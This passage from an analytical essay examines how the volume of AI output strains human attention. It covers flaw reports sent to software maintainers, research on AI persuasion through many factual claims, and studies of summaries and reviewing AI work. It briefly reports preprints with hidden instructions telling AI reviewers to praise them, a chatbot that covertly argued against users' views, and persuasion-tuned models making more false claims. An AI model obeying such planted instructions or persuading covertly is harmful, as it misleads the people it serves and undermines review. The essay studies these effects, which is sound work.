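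The same problem exists on a larger scale. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have made fixes that the ledger did not yet show. But assessing 4,866 reports at four hours each would take one full-time person almost ten years.

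Capping these reports could leave real flaws open while attackers use similar tools to find them. A charge makes more sense if it goes to the people who read the reports. At $50 an hour, four hours of assessment costs $200, so paying for all 4,866 reports would cost about $970,000. A large AI company could afford that, and the money would pay for more maintainers, though they would need time to learn the code. A large sender can also adjust its own pace. In his update of December 5, 2026, Stenberg mentions another 25 minor findings from Anthropic, which curl set aside until after its next release.

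### Who the rules shut out

A $10 bond is 20 minutes' pay for someone who earns $30 an hour and five hours' pay for someone who earns $2. Even a sender who is sure of a refund must have the money first. Institutions can reduce this burden by giving everyone a few free submissions and charging only for more, so that the fee falls mainly on people who send a lot. They can also waive the fee for people who can't pay. Both measures require some check on identity, which is a problem for people without documents or with reasons to hide their names.

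Caps are unfair to people who honestly produce a lot. An author with eight good papers has to hold three back from STOC or ask for an exception. A supervisor who works with many students may run out of places, which costs a student the chance to submit through no fault of their own. Curl has a less strict rule for code contributions. Each person may have only two open at once, whether or not they used AI, but can submit another as soon as the project deals with one. A productive contributor can still send dozens a year, at a rate the maintainers can handle.

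Courts and regulators have less freedom than conferences to use any of these methods. A litigant can't choose another legal system the way a rejected author can go to another conference. Naito accepts that a cap on court filings would be much harder to justify, because access to the courts is a right.

Filters can start a contest between the AI systems that write submissions and those that screen them. In 2025, Nikkei found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. Senders can also run their drafts through a similar filter and keep rewriting until one passes. Whether this rewriting does harm depends on what the filter checks. If it favors confident prose, everyone's prose will become more confident and the reader learns nothing. If it runs the code attached to a bug report to confirm that the program crashes, the easiest way to pass is to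 find a real crash.

Even that shows only that a bug exists. Many of curl's new reports describe odd combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and someone who knows how people use the program still has to decide whether they matter. The project now has AI bots review contributed code, but its maintainers still approve every change.

### What is left for the model

The assistant's conduct still matters when recipients set the rules, because most of those rules rely on facts that the sender supplies. An assistant shouldn't help someone open extra accounts to get around a cap, or falsely tick a box stating that nobody used AI. It also shouldn't exaggerate the severity of a flaw. Stenberg writes that researchers almost never understate a problem, which makes the stated severity nearly useless for deciding what to read first.

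The assistant can also do work that would otherwise fall to the recipient. Suppose a researcher asks it to report 30 possible flaws to the curl project. It could look up the project's rules, try to reproduce each flaw, merge duplicates, label ordinary bugs as bugs and draft fixes. If that leaves 12 reports, and each report takes four hours to handle, the maintainers save 72 hours and the researcher is more likely to get an answer. The assistant can do this without judging how much the maintainers' attention is worth compared with the researcher's goals, and a researcher with honest aims would rarely object.

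When the assistant works for the recipient, it should keep what it filters out and record why, so that a person can check a sample. A maintainer who spends half an hour a week reading 20 rejected reports might notice that the filter has started to discard reports of real flaws.

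## Does a large volume of claims inform people or weaken their scrutiny?

Someone who reads 37 factual claims about immigration in a 14-minute chat has no time to look most of them up, and can't test them directly, as a software maintainer can test a reported flaw by running the code. The claims may leave that person better informed, or they may persuade only because there are too many to check.

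Most of the evidence comes from two sets of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Both measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a speaker makes in a conversation. The researchers instructed the AI to change people's minds, so the results apply more directly to campaign chatbots than to an assistant that answers a question.

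### Persuasion rises with the number of claims

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political stances. Participants rated their agreement with a stance from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Persuasion was measured as the difference, in percentage points, between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

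Each model received one of eight instructions at random. One was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out the person's views before arguing. A plain instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The factual instruction worked best, moving people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain one. Moral appeals and drawing people out did worse than the plain instruction.

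Hackenburg and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out every checkable statement in about 669,000 messages, which yielded 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also reviewed 198 messages. Their results agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, although all 198 messages came from one model.

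Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction to use facts can also change a model's tone and structure, so 0.30 is not strictly the effect of adding one claim. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a wide margin of error (0.09 to 0.99). Across all conditions, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

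Accuracy fell when models were pushed to be more persuasive. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. But when GPT-4o's March 2025 version was given the factual instruction, its claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Open models also became slightly less accurate when their replies were selected with a reward model, a program trained to predict which reply would persuade.

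Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining every technique would move people by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive AI would therefore give people more than three times as many accurate claims as average (about 16 versus 5) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (about 7 versus 1).

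The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After they controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive. An AI that checked its facts might therefore persuade people just as well.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

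*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received the factual instruction in the three experiments on political attitudes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

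AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, and beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people by 5.6. It beat 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, by 5.9. The strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. No individual human did better than the average AI. In a separate experiment on giving to Save the Children, AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by about 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers.

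Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation but were only one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds to write them, while AI averaged 294 words in under a second. The researchers then restricted some of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (margin of error about ±1.7).

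Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which suggests that padding alone would not have the same effect.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so the debaters must have gone from about 3 claims to about 4.5. The slowed AI made 12 and persuaded no better than they did. If going from 12 claims to 37 adds about four points, then on a logarithmic scale going from 4.5 to 12 should add nearly four as well. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or had some human advantage that made up for making fewer.

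### The time it takes to read and check

The table below uses the 2026 figures for words, writing time and AI claims, and the estimates above for the debaters' claims. It assumes people read 240 words a minute and need four minutes to check a claim. The four minutes is a guess, since a quick search might take one minute and checking a disputed statistic might take an hour.

| Speaker | Words per reply | Seconds to write | Seconds to read | Claims per conversation | Minutes to check them all |
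|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debater | 54 | 95 | 14 | about 3 | 12 |
| Coached debater | 59 | 110 | 15 | about 4.5 | 18 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 14 | about 12 | 48 |
| AI | 294 | under 1 | 74 | about 37 | 148 |

A human debater spends almost seven times as long writing a reply as the participant spends reading it. With AI, the participant does nearly all the work. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, but checking everything the AI wrote would take about two and a half hours, or 37 minutes at one minute per claim.

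Most people would check no more than a few claims. Suppose one claim in five is false and a reader has 12 minutes, enough to check three at random. If the writer made five claims, one is false, and the reader has a 60% chance of finding it. If the writer made 37, about seven are false, and the reader will miss nearly all of them, finding 0.6 on average. The same effort therefore protects the reader much less when the writer makes more claims.

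People also failed to notice the false claims without checking. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had "lied or made things up". Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the humans, so participants' protection from false claims depended mostly on which model they got.

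Software can do some of this checking. The researchers relied on AI for their fact-checking, and an assistant could run a similar check before it sends a message. This would be a better remedy than telling people to be more careful, because it would take none of the reader's time.

### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, and say that their data cannot distinguish between them.

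A large volume of claims may persuade people mostly by informing them, since someone who learns ten relevant facts has more reason to change their mind than someone who learns three. If so, limiting the number of claims would withhold good reasons. An assistant would have a duty to be accurate, because readers accept false evidence along with true, but no general duty to make fewer claims.

More claims may also raise the odds of including the argument that matters to a particular person. If each claim has a 5% chance of being that argument, 12 claims have a 46% chance of including it and 37 have an 85% chance. Most of the 37 would then be wasted on any one reader, so an assistant should ask what the reader cares about and send only what is relevant. The 2025 experiments give some reason to doubt this explanation, because giving models information about the person, sometimes including the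 person's own reasons for their view, increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points.

People may instead treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. An AI with 37 poor arguments could then persuade more people than an opponent with five good ones. This explanation most strongly supports limiting the number of claims, because the extra claims would persuade by replacing the reader's judgement.

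In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested whether people use the number of arguments as a cue, in an experiment that Catapano describes in *15 reasons you should read this article!*. Students read three or nine arguments for a campus policy, a compulsory exam, and the arguments were either strong or weak. The researchers varied the stakes by saying the exam would begin either the next year or ten years later (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014, *"Top 10" reasons*). Students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with more at stake were also more persuaded by nine strong arguments than by three, but they were less persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three weak ones.

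If the same holds for AI, a large volume of claims would mainly mislead people who don't care much about the issue. That may include many paid participants discussing a policy chosen by a researcher. But the older research is inconsistent. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) found that six arguments changed more minds than two among people who expected to discuss the topic later, but the number made no difference among people who didn't. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three and found no significant overall effect.

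People can also treat length itself as a reason to agree, even when the arguments stay the same. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, gave 120 students three arguments against environmental preservation, in either a short version or one about twice as long with essentially the same information. Students who had recalled few facts or experiences about the subject beforehand moved about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale with the long version than with the short one. Length made no clear difference to the others. The groups were small, and the difference between them in the effect of length was not statistically significant.

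The 2026 experiments show a similar pattern. AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. This could be because less knowledgeable people rely on volume as a cue, or because they have more to learn from a large volume of claims.

Extra arguments sometimes make a message less persuasive. Weaver and colleagues showed 34 smokers either a health agency's ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest. On a seven-point scale, inclination to quit averaged 5.4 among smokers who saw two reasons and 3.9 among those who saw ten. A similar test with 107 students found that three reasons to vote worked better than ten. In one of Catapano's experiments, a social media post with nine arguments for a brand of coffee made its writer seem more expert than a post with three, but also more biased, and readers were no more interested in trying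 the coffee.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Hackenburg's. A smoker can immediately see that better-smelling clothes are a weaker reason to quit than avoiding a heart attack. Few people can tell so quickly whether a statistic about hospital waiting times is wrong or irrelevant, so weak claims of that kind may not make a message less persuasive.

Speed may matter too, since Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. Participants could take up to four minutes over each reply, so the AI did not force them to hurry, but with a human debater they had to wait through 95 seconds of typing. If the pause is what matters, an assistant could make just as many claims in shorter messages and let the reader respond to each. The slowed AI wrote shorter messages and took longer to send them, so the experiment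 can't show which change removed its lead.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the attitude experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In the 2025 study, by comparison, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

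Psychologists generally expect opinions that people form without much thought to fade faster. If volume had only overwhelmed people, AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. Instead, 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. This counts somewhat against that explanation, but the evidence is weak because both remaining effects were small and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

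The decay also limits how much good or harm one conversation can do. People who talk to an assistant every week might be affected more, but these experiments did not test that.

### Experiments that support or challenge the volume account

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that the volume of claims alone explains persuasion. In two experiments with 2,193 US adults who believed a conspiracy theory, an AI argued against the theory. When the researchers told it to keep its replies short, it wrote an average of 588 words instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. This did not detectably reduce its effect, but telling it to persuade without evidence or argument did reduce it. One tailored message also worked about as well as a conversation, whereas in the 2025 political experiments conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive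 than a 200-word message.

This suggests that relevant evidence matters more than a large amount of text. But the short replies also made more claims per 100 words, about 3.0 compared with 2.1. Only 137 people read them, and the researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a halving of the effect. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims would reduce persuasion by about 2.6 points, which the researchers could easily have missed.

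The facts also supported the AI's position in those conversations. Even then, people may learn a conclusion without learning how to judge the next claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with an AI reduced people's belief in false stories but did not give them any lasting skill at telling true from false.

Warnings can restore some scrutiny without reducing the number of claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its persuasive effect by 6.8 points and led people to argue back more. That chatbot made about two claims per message, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 experiments, probably because it used a newer model. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), with 3,208 participants, found that even a short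 general warning helped people resist persuasion.

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Scrutiny may weaken a one-sided political case more than it weakens a well-supported correction. If so, a warning is better targeted than a limit, because it reduces the influence of weak arguments and leaves strong ones mostly intact. But the topics and participants also differed, so this explanation is only a possibility.

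Limiting how many claims an AI makes would do little about some other kinds of influence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), an AI asked people to sign real petitions. Of eight strategies, providing information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined it with all the others. How much people felt they had learned was closely correlated with how much their attitudes changed, but not with whether they signed.

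Persuading people with a large volume of claims also requires them to keep reading. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For eight weeks, some used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without suspicion. This had little effect because the subject rarely came up, but a single openly persuasive conversation at the end did change people's views. Participants in the Hackenburg experiments were paid for their attention, whereas many people outside a study would stop reading after two long messages.

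*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that when AI agents tried to persuade one another, longer arguments generally worked better, with diminishing returns. These agents don't get tired of reading, so fatigue is probably not the only reason longer text persuades, though language models may have their own biases towards length.

### What a limit would cost

When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, participants rated their own learning about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of the AI's arguments fell by about the same amount, and their enjoyment of the conversation fell by about 6 points. If the learning ratings reflect real learning, such a limit would deprive people of something valuable, particularly those who know little about politics and seldom read about it.

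How informed participants felt is a poor measure of what they learned, though. They felt they had learned just as much from false claims, and these ratings did not test what they knew afterwards. Some of the 12 points may therefore reflect misinformation that participants did not see because of the limit.

A flat limit is also a crude way to remove false claims. If one claim in five is false, cutting 37 claims to 12 removes about 20 true claims and 5 false ones. The limit does save time, since a full conversation with the unrestricted AI contained about 1,900 words, which take eight minutes to read, and one with the slowed AI contained about 350, which take a minute and a half. An assistant could save much of that time while losing fewer true claims if it checked its claims, dropped any it couldn't support, led with the strongest few and offered the rest. The coached debaters' results suggest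 that a few well-chosen claims can be as effective as a larger number.

A limit would also be unfair if only one side followed it. Suppose two campaigns use chatbots to reach the same voters, and one keeps to 12 claims while the other makes 37. Based on the 2026 results, the first campaign would give up about four points of persuasion per conversation, even if its claims were all true and its rival's were not. A rule that covered both campaigns would avoid this, but an individual developer can't impose one.

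The case for making fewer claims depends on who chose the number. Someone who asks for every serious argument about a wind farm should get all twelve, and if the assistant has checked them, the main downside is a few more minutes of reading. A voter who gets an unexpected message from a campaign's chatbot didn't ask for 37 claims, and the campaign benefits if the voter can't check them. The chatbot should disclose that it intends to persuade, make a few claims at a time, and give a source for each so that the voter can check it in seconds rather than minutes.

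### An experiment that would separate informing from overwhelming

Researchers could learn more by separately varying the factors that the 2026 limit changed together. Participants would discuss an unfamiliar policy with an AI that made either 12 or 36 claims. The claims would be either strong or weak evidence, and the AI would either send each message immediately or wait 90 seconds first. All the claims would be true, with the weak ones trivial or barely relevant, so that nobody left the study misinformed. In each of the eight resulting groups, the AI would argue for the policy with half the participants and against it with the other half.

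Each message would contain the same number of words, so the groups with 36 claims would get more messages. A few additional groups would read 12 claims padded to the length of 36. The eight main groups would have 1,500 conversations each, or 12,000 in total. This is fewer than the 2026 study had, but detecting small interactions between the factors would take more conversations.

The researchers would measure opinions immediately and again a month later. They would also test what participants knew about the policy and ask them to list objections to what the AI had said. Another group would spend an hour with a balanced, fact-checked briefing, to show what people think once they have had time to consider both sides.

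If volume informs people, 36 strong claims should persuade more than 12, while 36 weak ones should add little. Participants who read more strong claims should score higher on the test, and their opinions should be closer to those of the briefing group. If volume overwhelms people, 36 weak claims should persuade almost as well as 36 strong ones, and the 90-second pauses should reduce the effect. Participants should list fewer objections without learning more, and those who heard opposite sides should end up further apart. The researchers could also add a group in which the AI first asks what matters to the participant and then chooses 12 of the 36 strong claims to suit them. This would test whether volume works because a longer list is more likely to include the right argument for that person. If those 12 persuade as well as all 36, the other 24 take up the reader's time without making the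 case more persuasive.

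## Do assistants save readers' attention or use it up?

Suppose a council officer has to read an 18,000-word report, and an assistant condenses it to 300 words. The officer's reading time falls from 75 minutes to just over one. The officer then has the assistant write a briefing paper for 12 councillors, and it runs to 3,000 words when 1,000 would have been enough. The summary saved the officer about 74 minutes, but the extra 2,000 words in the briefing take the councillors a combined 100 minutes to read.

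People who say assistants save attention are usually thinking of summaries, while critics have briefing papers in mind. Researchers have studied both since 2025 but have rarely measured them together, and most estimates of the burden on colleagues come from asking people how much time they lost.

### Searching with an assistant

In a 2025 paper, Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues had people research products with either a language model or an ordinary search engine. People who used the model finished faster, with fewer queries, and were about as accurate on routine questions. But when the model was wrong, many of them accepted its answer. They caught more of these errors when the researchers used colour to highlight how confident the model was.

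Chat can also make a search slower. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) asked residents of New York and New Jersey to choose from several thousand real events. Some participants could win tickets to the event they chose, so they had a reason to choose well. One group used menus and a plain search box, another used only an AI chat window, and a third used menus with an AI search box. The chat-only group spent 26% longer searching than the others and valued their choices less. The group with menus and AI search valued their choices about 22% more than the chat-only group, but did no better than the group with menus and plain search.

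Without a menu, people had to guess what the catalogue included. They often asked for kinds of events it didn't have, or searched too narrowly. Writing prompts also took effort they could have spent comparing results, and many picked one of the first suggestions. Using a better model, GPT-5.4 instead of the older GPT-4.1 mini, made little difference to the results.

Google now shows many people AI summaries they didn't ask for, called "AI Overviews", above its search results. In early 2026, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension that removed the overviews for some of them at random. They report in ProMarket that an overview reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. People searched about as often as before, so they visited fewer pages per search. According to PPC Land, the overviews did not improve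 people's experience of search. Getting the same answer from fewer pages would still save attention, but people may be just as satisfied with a wrong summary they believe as with a correct one.

People may also use the time they save to browse other pages. UCLA Anderson Review describes browsing data in which searches with words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply after people adopted chatbots, while total browsing barely changed. The fall came after about 20 weeks, which the researchers think people spent learning which answers they no longer needed to check with a web search. People choose when to adopt a chatbot, so something else, such as a new project at work, could explain part of the change.

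### What people learn from summaries

A summary can save time and still leave out what the reader needed. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read plain-language summaries written by people, which averaged 398 words, and others written by an AI they exchanged messages with, which averaged 285. Participants understood more with the interactive AI, even though its summaries take about 28 seconds less to read. Half a minute of typing questions would use up that saving. Longer conversations did not clearly produce larger gains in understanding, so a few good questions may be enough.

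*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either a language model's synthesis or ordinary web links. People who read the synthesis tended to develop shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. Explaining a subject to someone else takes deeper knowledge than that. Melumad and Yun think the difference arises because people who follow links have to find and combine information for themselves.

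In an experiment described by infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 evaluators rated these participants' advice without knowing where it came from. They found advice based on a language model less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. PsyPost points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. Someone advising a friend about a real illness might question the AI further or check its sources.

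Studies of students suggest the same thing. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which people who researched a question with ChatGPT reported less mental load than those who used a search engine, but seemed to go into less depth. In another study, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement but did worse on tests than those who used traditional methods.

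Still, making people read longer or work harder doesn't necessarily help them learn more. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) tested several ways of adding notes to a text, some requiring readers to write and others leaving the writing to AI. The 32 participants did not understand the text better when they did more of the work, though a study this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

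### Work that colleagues have to repair

The best-known estimate of how much of other people's time AI text takes up comes from a September 2025 survey of American office workers by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab. The survey covered "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. *Workslop*, an academic paper on the research, reports that 38% of 962 workers had received such work from colleagues. These workers said dealing with it took about 3.4 hours a month. About 53% of all respondents admitted to sending some.

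BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* estimates that recipients spend an hour and 51 minutes on each case, at a cost of $186 per employee per month. It also says this is only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. If recipients would have spent the rest of the time on the task anyway, the extra cost is closer to $34 a month.

These figures are people's own estimates of the time they spent on work they already considered bad, and they may have been wrong about whether AI wrote it. To measure how much AI has added, researchers would also need to know how much time people lose to bad work that colleagues write unaided. Employees were producing poor memos and slides long before AI, as Axios noted in *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). BetterUp also has a commercial interest because it sells coaching as a remedy. Its page gives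 the sample size as both 1,004 and 1,150.

A later survey at one company suggests that the problem is real but also found large time savings. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied staff at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, including AI ones. Of the 299 who answered a question about colleagues' work, 55% had handled material they suspected AI had written, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Over a month, that is about twice the figure in the workslop survey, but JetBrains asked about all suspected AI material, including good work. Technical staff who used coding agents reported saving a median of ten hours a week.

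If those estimates are right, JetBrains staff save much more time than they lose. But the people who lose time aren't always the ones who save it. Team leads were more likely than other staff to have handled suspected AI material (73% versus 50%), but they reported no more benefit from AI.

Many workers expect the sender to keep AI-assisted work from wasting the recipient's attention. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft staff what co-workers do well and badly when they use AI on work they share. About 64% of those who answered said the sender should read or check the work before sending it. About 19% objected to senders who leave the recipient to check, shorten or redo it. One complained of having to do "more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". The question was open-ended, so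 more staff would probably agree with each of these views if asked about it directly.

### The time it takes to review

Users also have to review what an assistant writes for them, and they can badly misjudge how long this takes. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had worked faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and coding models have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. But JetBrains staff could have made the same mistake when they said they saved ten hours a week.

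The JetBrains survey also shows that saving time doesn't always reduce mental effort. Among technical users, 51% said coding agents had reduced their mental load and 31% said agents had increased it. These answers had almost no correlation with the hours they reported saving. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

Skipping the review can waste more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which reviewers, apparently language models, checked drafts with a 30% error rate. When the reviewers knew the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the researchers told them the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

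Under the test's assumptions, the false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of work later, because each error that got through took 600 minutes to fix. Reviewers who looked up a line that exposed an error always corrected the error. An assistant could therefore save a reviewer time by pointing out the figures it is least sure of, as long as it doesn't make the rest of the draft sound more reliable than it is.

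A few bad drafts can also delay all the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models work in which AI shortens the first draft but some errors survive review and need correcting later. It recommends that researchers report how much handling times vary, as well as the average. A standard formula for one reviewer who receives documents at random times shows why:

average wait = a × E[S²] ÷ (2 × (1 − a × E[S]))

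Here a is the average number of documents arriving per minute, S is the time a document takes to handle, and E means the average. If one document arrives every 80 minutes on average and each takes 60 minutes, a document waits an average of 90 minutes before the reviewer starts on it. Suppose that with AI, nine in ten documents take 40 minutes, but one in ten takes 200 because it needs repair. The average handling time falls to 56 minutes, but the average wait rises to 113 minutes because other documents wait while the reviewer repairs a bad one.

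*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) says that academic reviewers of suspicious survey articles have spent time verifying references instead of evaluating what the articles contributed. This position paper argues for one side, but the extra work is easy to understand, because a reviewer who suspects that some references are invented can't trust any of them without checking.

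### What a short answer leaves out

In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most models made broader claims than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in summaries by models as in those by people. These models are now several generations old, but the newer ones in the study tended to do worse than the older ones.

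The words that limit a claim are easy to cut. Cutting "in adults under 65" saves the reader about a second, but an 80-year-old patient may then conclude that a treatment is safe for them.

Asking for brevity can also cause errors. The AI testing company Giskard reported in 2025 that instructions to be concise made most of the models it tested less reliable. In the worst cases, they became about 20% worse at avoiding false statements. Giskard argued that correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it. For example, someone who asks which antibiotic works best for flu needs to be told that antibiotics don't work on viruses, but naming a drug would be shorter.

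A short text may take more attention than a longer one. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they read news articles of 250 to 300 words. Everyone first read articles with no label about AI. One group then read articles with a one-line label, such as one saying that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The other group's labels explained what AI had done and what human editors had checked. Readers' eyes rested on the page for about 59 seconds with the one-line label, 49 with the detailed one and 53 with none.

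Prajod and colleagues suggest that readers examined the article more closely because the one-line label made them wonder what AI had done but didn't tell them. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Compared with no label, the one-line label took significantly more attention only for lifestyle news. The two labels also went to different groups of about 15 people each, so one group may have read more slowly. Readers with the detailed label may have skimmed, and neither label changed how much mental effort people reported.

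### Why adding every warning fails too

An assistant could include every limitation and warning to avoid leaving anything out. Lawmakers have often taken this approach by requiring companies, doctors and lenders to inform people before they make a decision. In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that these mandates usually fail, partly because a single disclosure can contain more than people can take in, and partly because people receive so many that even short ones add up. Each new warning seems like a small burden to the lawmaker who proposes it, since it takes only a few seconds to read.

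Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website they visited would need about 201 hours a year, or 25 eight-hour days. Hardly anyone does this, so the policies take up little attention. But most people also learn nothing from them, and a company can still say it informed its users. For a similar reason, some of the Microsoft staff in Choudhuri and colleagues' study objected to coworkers adding "please verify" to AI work. The sender leaves the checking to the recipient without saying what needs to be checked.

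Each added warning can also make readers less likely to notice the others. Suppose an answer about a drug contains ten warnings, and a reader takes in two of them at random. The reader has a one in five chance of noticing the warning about a dangerous interaction with another medicine they take. If the assistant includes only the two warnings that matter most to this reader, the reader will probably notice both. The assistant may not know which two matter most, but it can ask what else the reader takes, and answering that question takes less attention than reading eight irrelevant warnings.

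### A short answer first, with more on request

A layered answer starts with a short reply and lets the reader ask for more. The first layer answers the question and includes anything that would change what the reader should do. The second contains the reasons, sources and less important exceptions. Suppose the first layer has 60 words and the second has 600, and one reader in five opens the second. The average reader then spends 45 seconds reading, instead of the 165 seconds it takes to read both.

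People seem to like short labels that they can expand. In interviews, 15 of Prajod and colleagues' 34 participants suggested this design. Most preferred the detailed label to the one-line version, but six thought detailed labels were too long and that people would skip them, as they do cookie banners. The researchers didn't build or test an expandable label, so this is evidence about preferences, not comprehension. *ReLay* comes closer to a test, because its participants could ask questions and understood more from shorter summaries. But it also tailored the text to each person, which may be why they understood more.

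The main weakness of layers is that few people may open the second one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people very rarely clicked on the sources that AI Overviews cited. When there was no overview, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. More people might ask an assistant for details, because a follow-up question is more convenient than a link to another website. But even if one in five did, the other four would not see a warning in the second layer, so the first layer has to be safe for someone who reads nothing else.

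The assistant can also say what the second layer contains. If it offers to explain "how this affects people with kidney disease", those people know they should read on, and everyone else knows they can stop. A general offer of more detail doesn't help either group decide.

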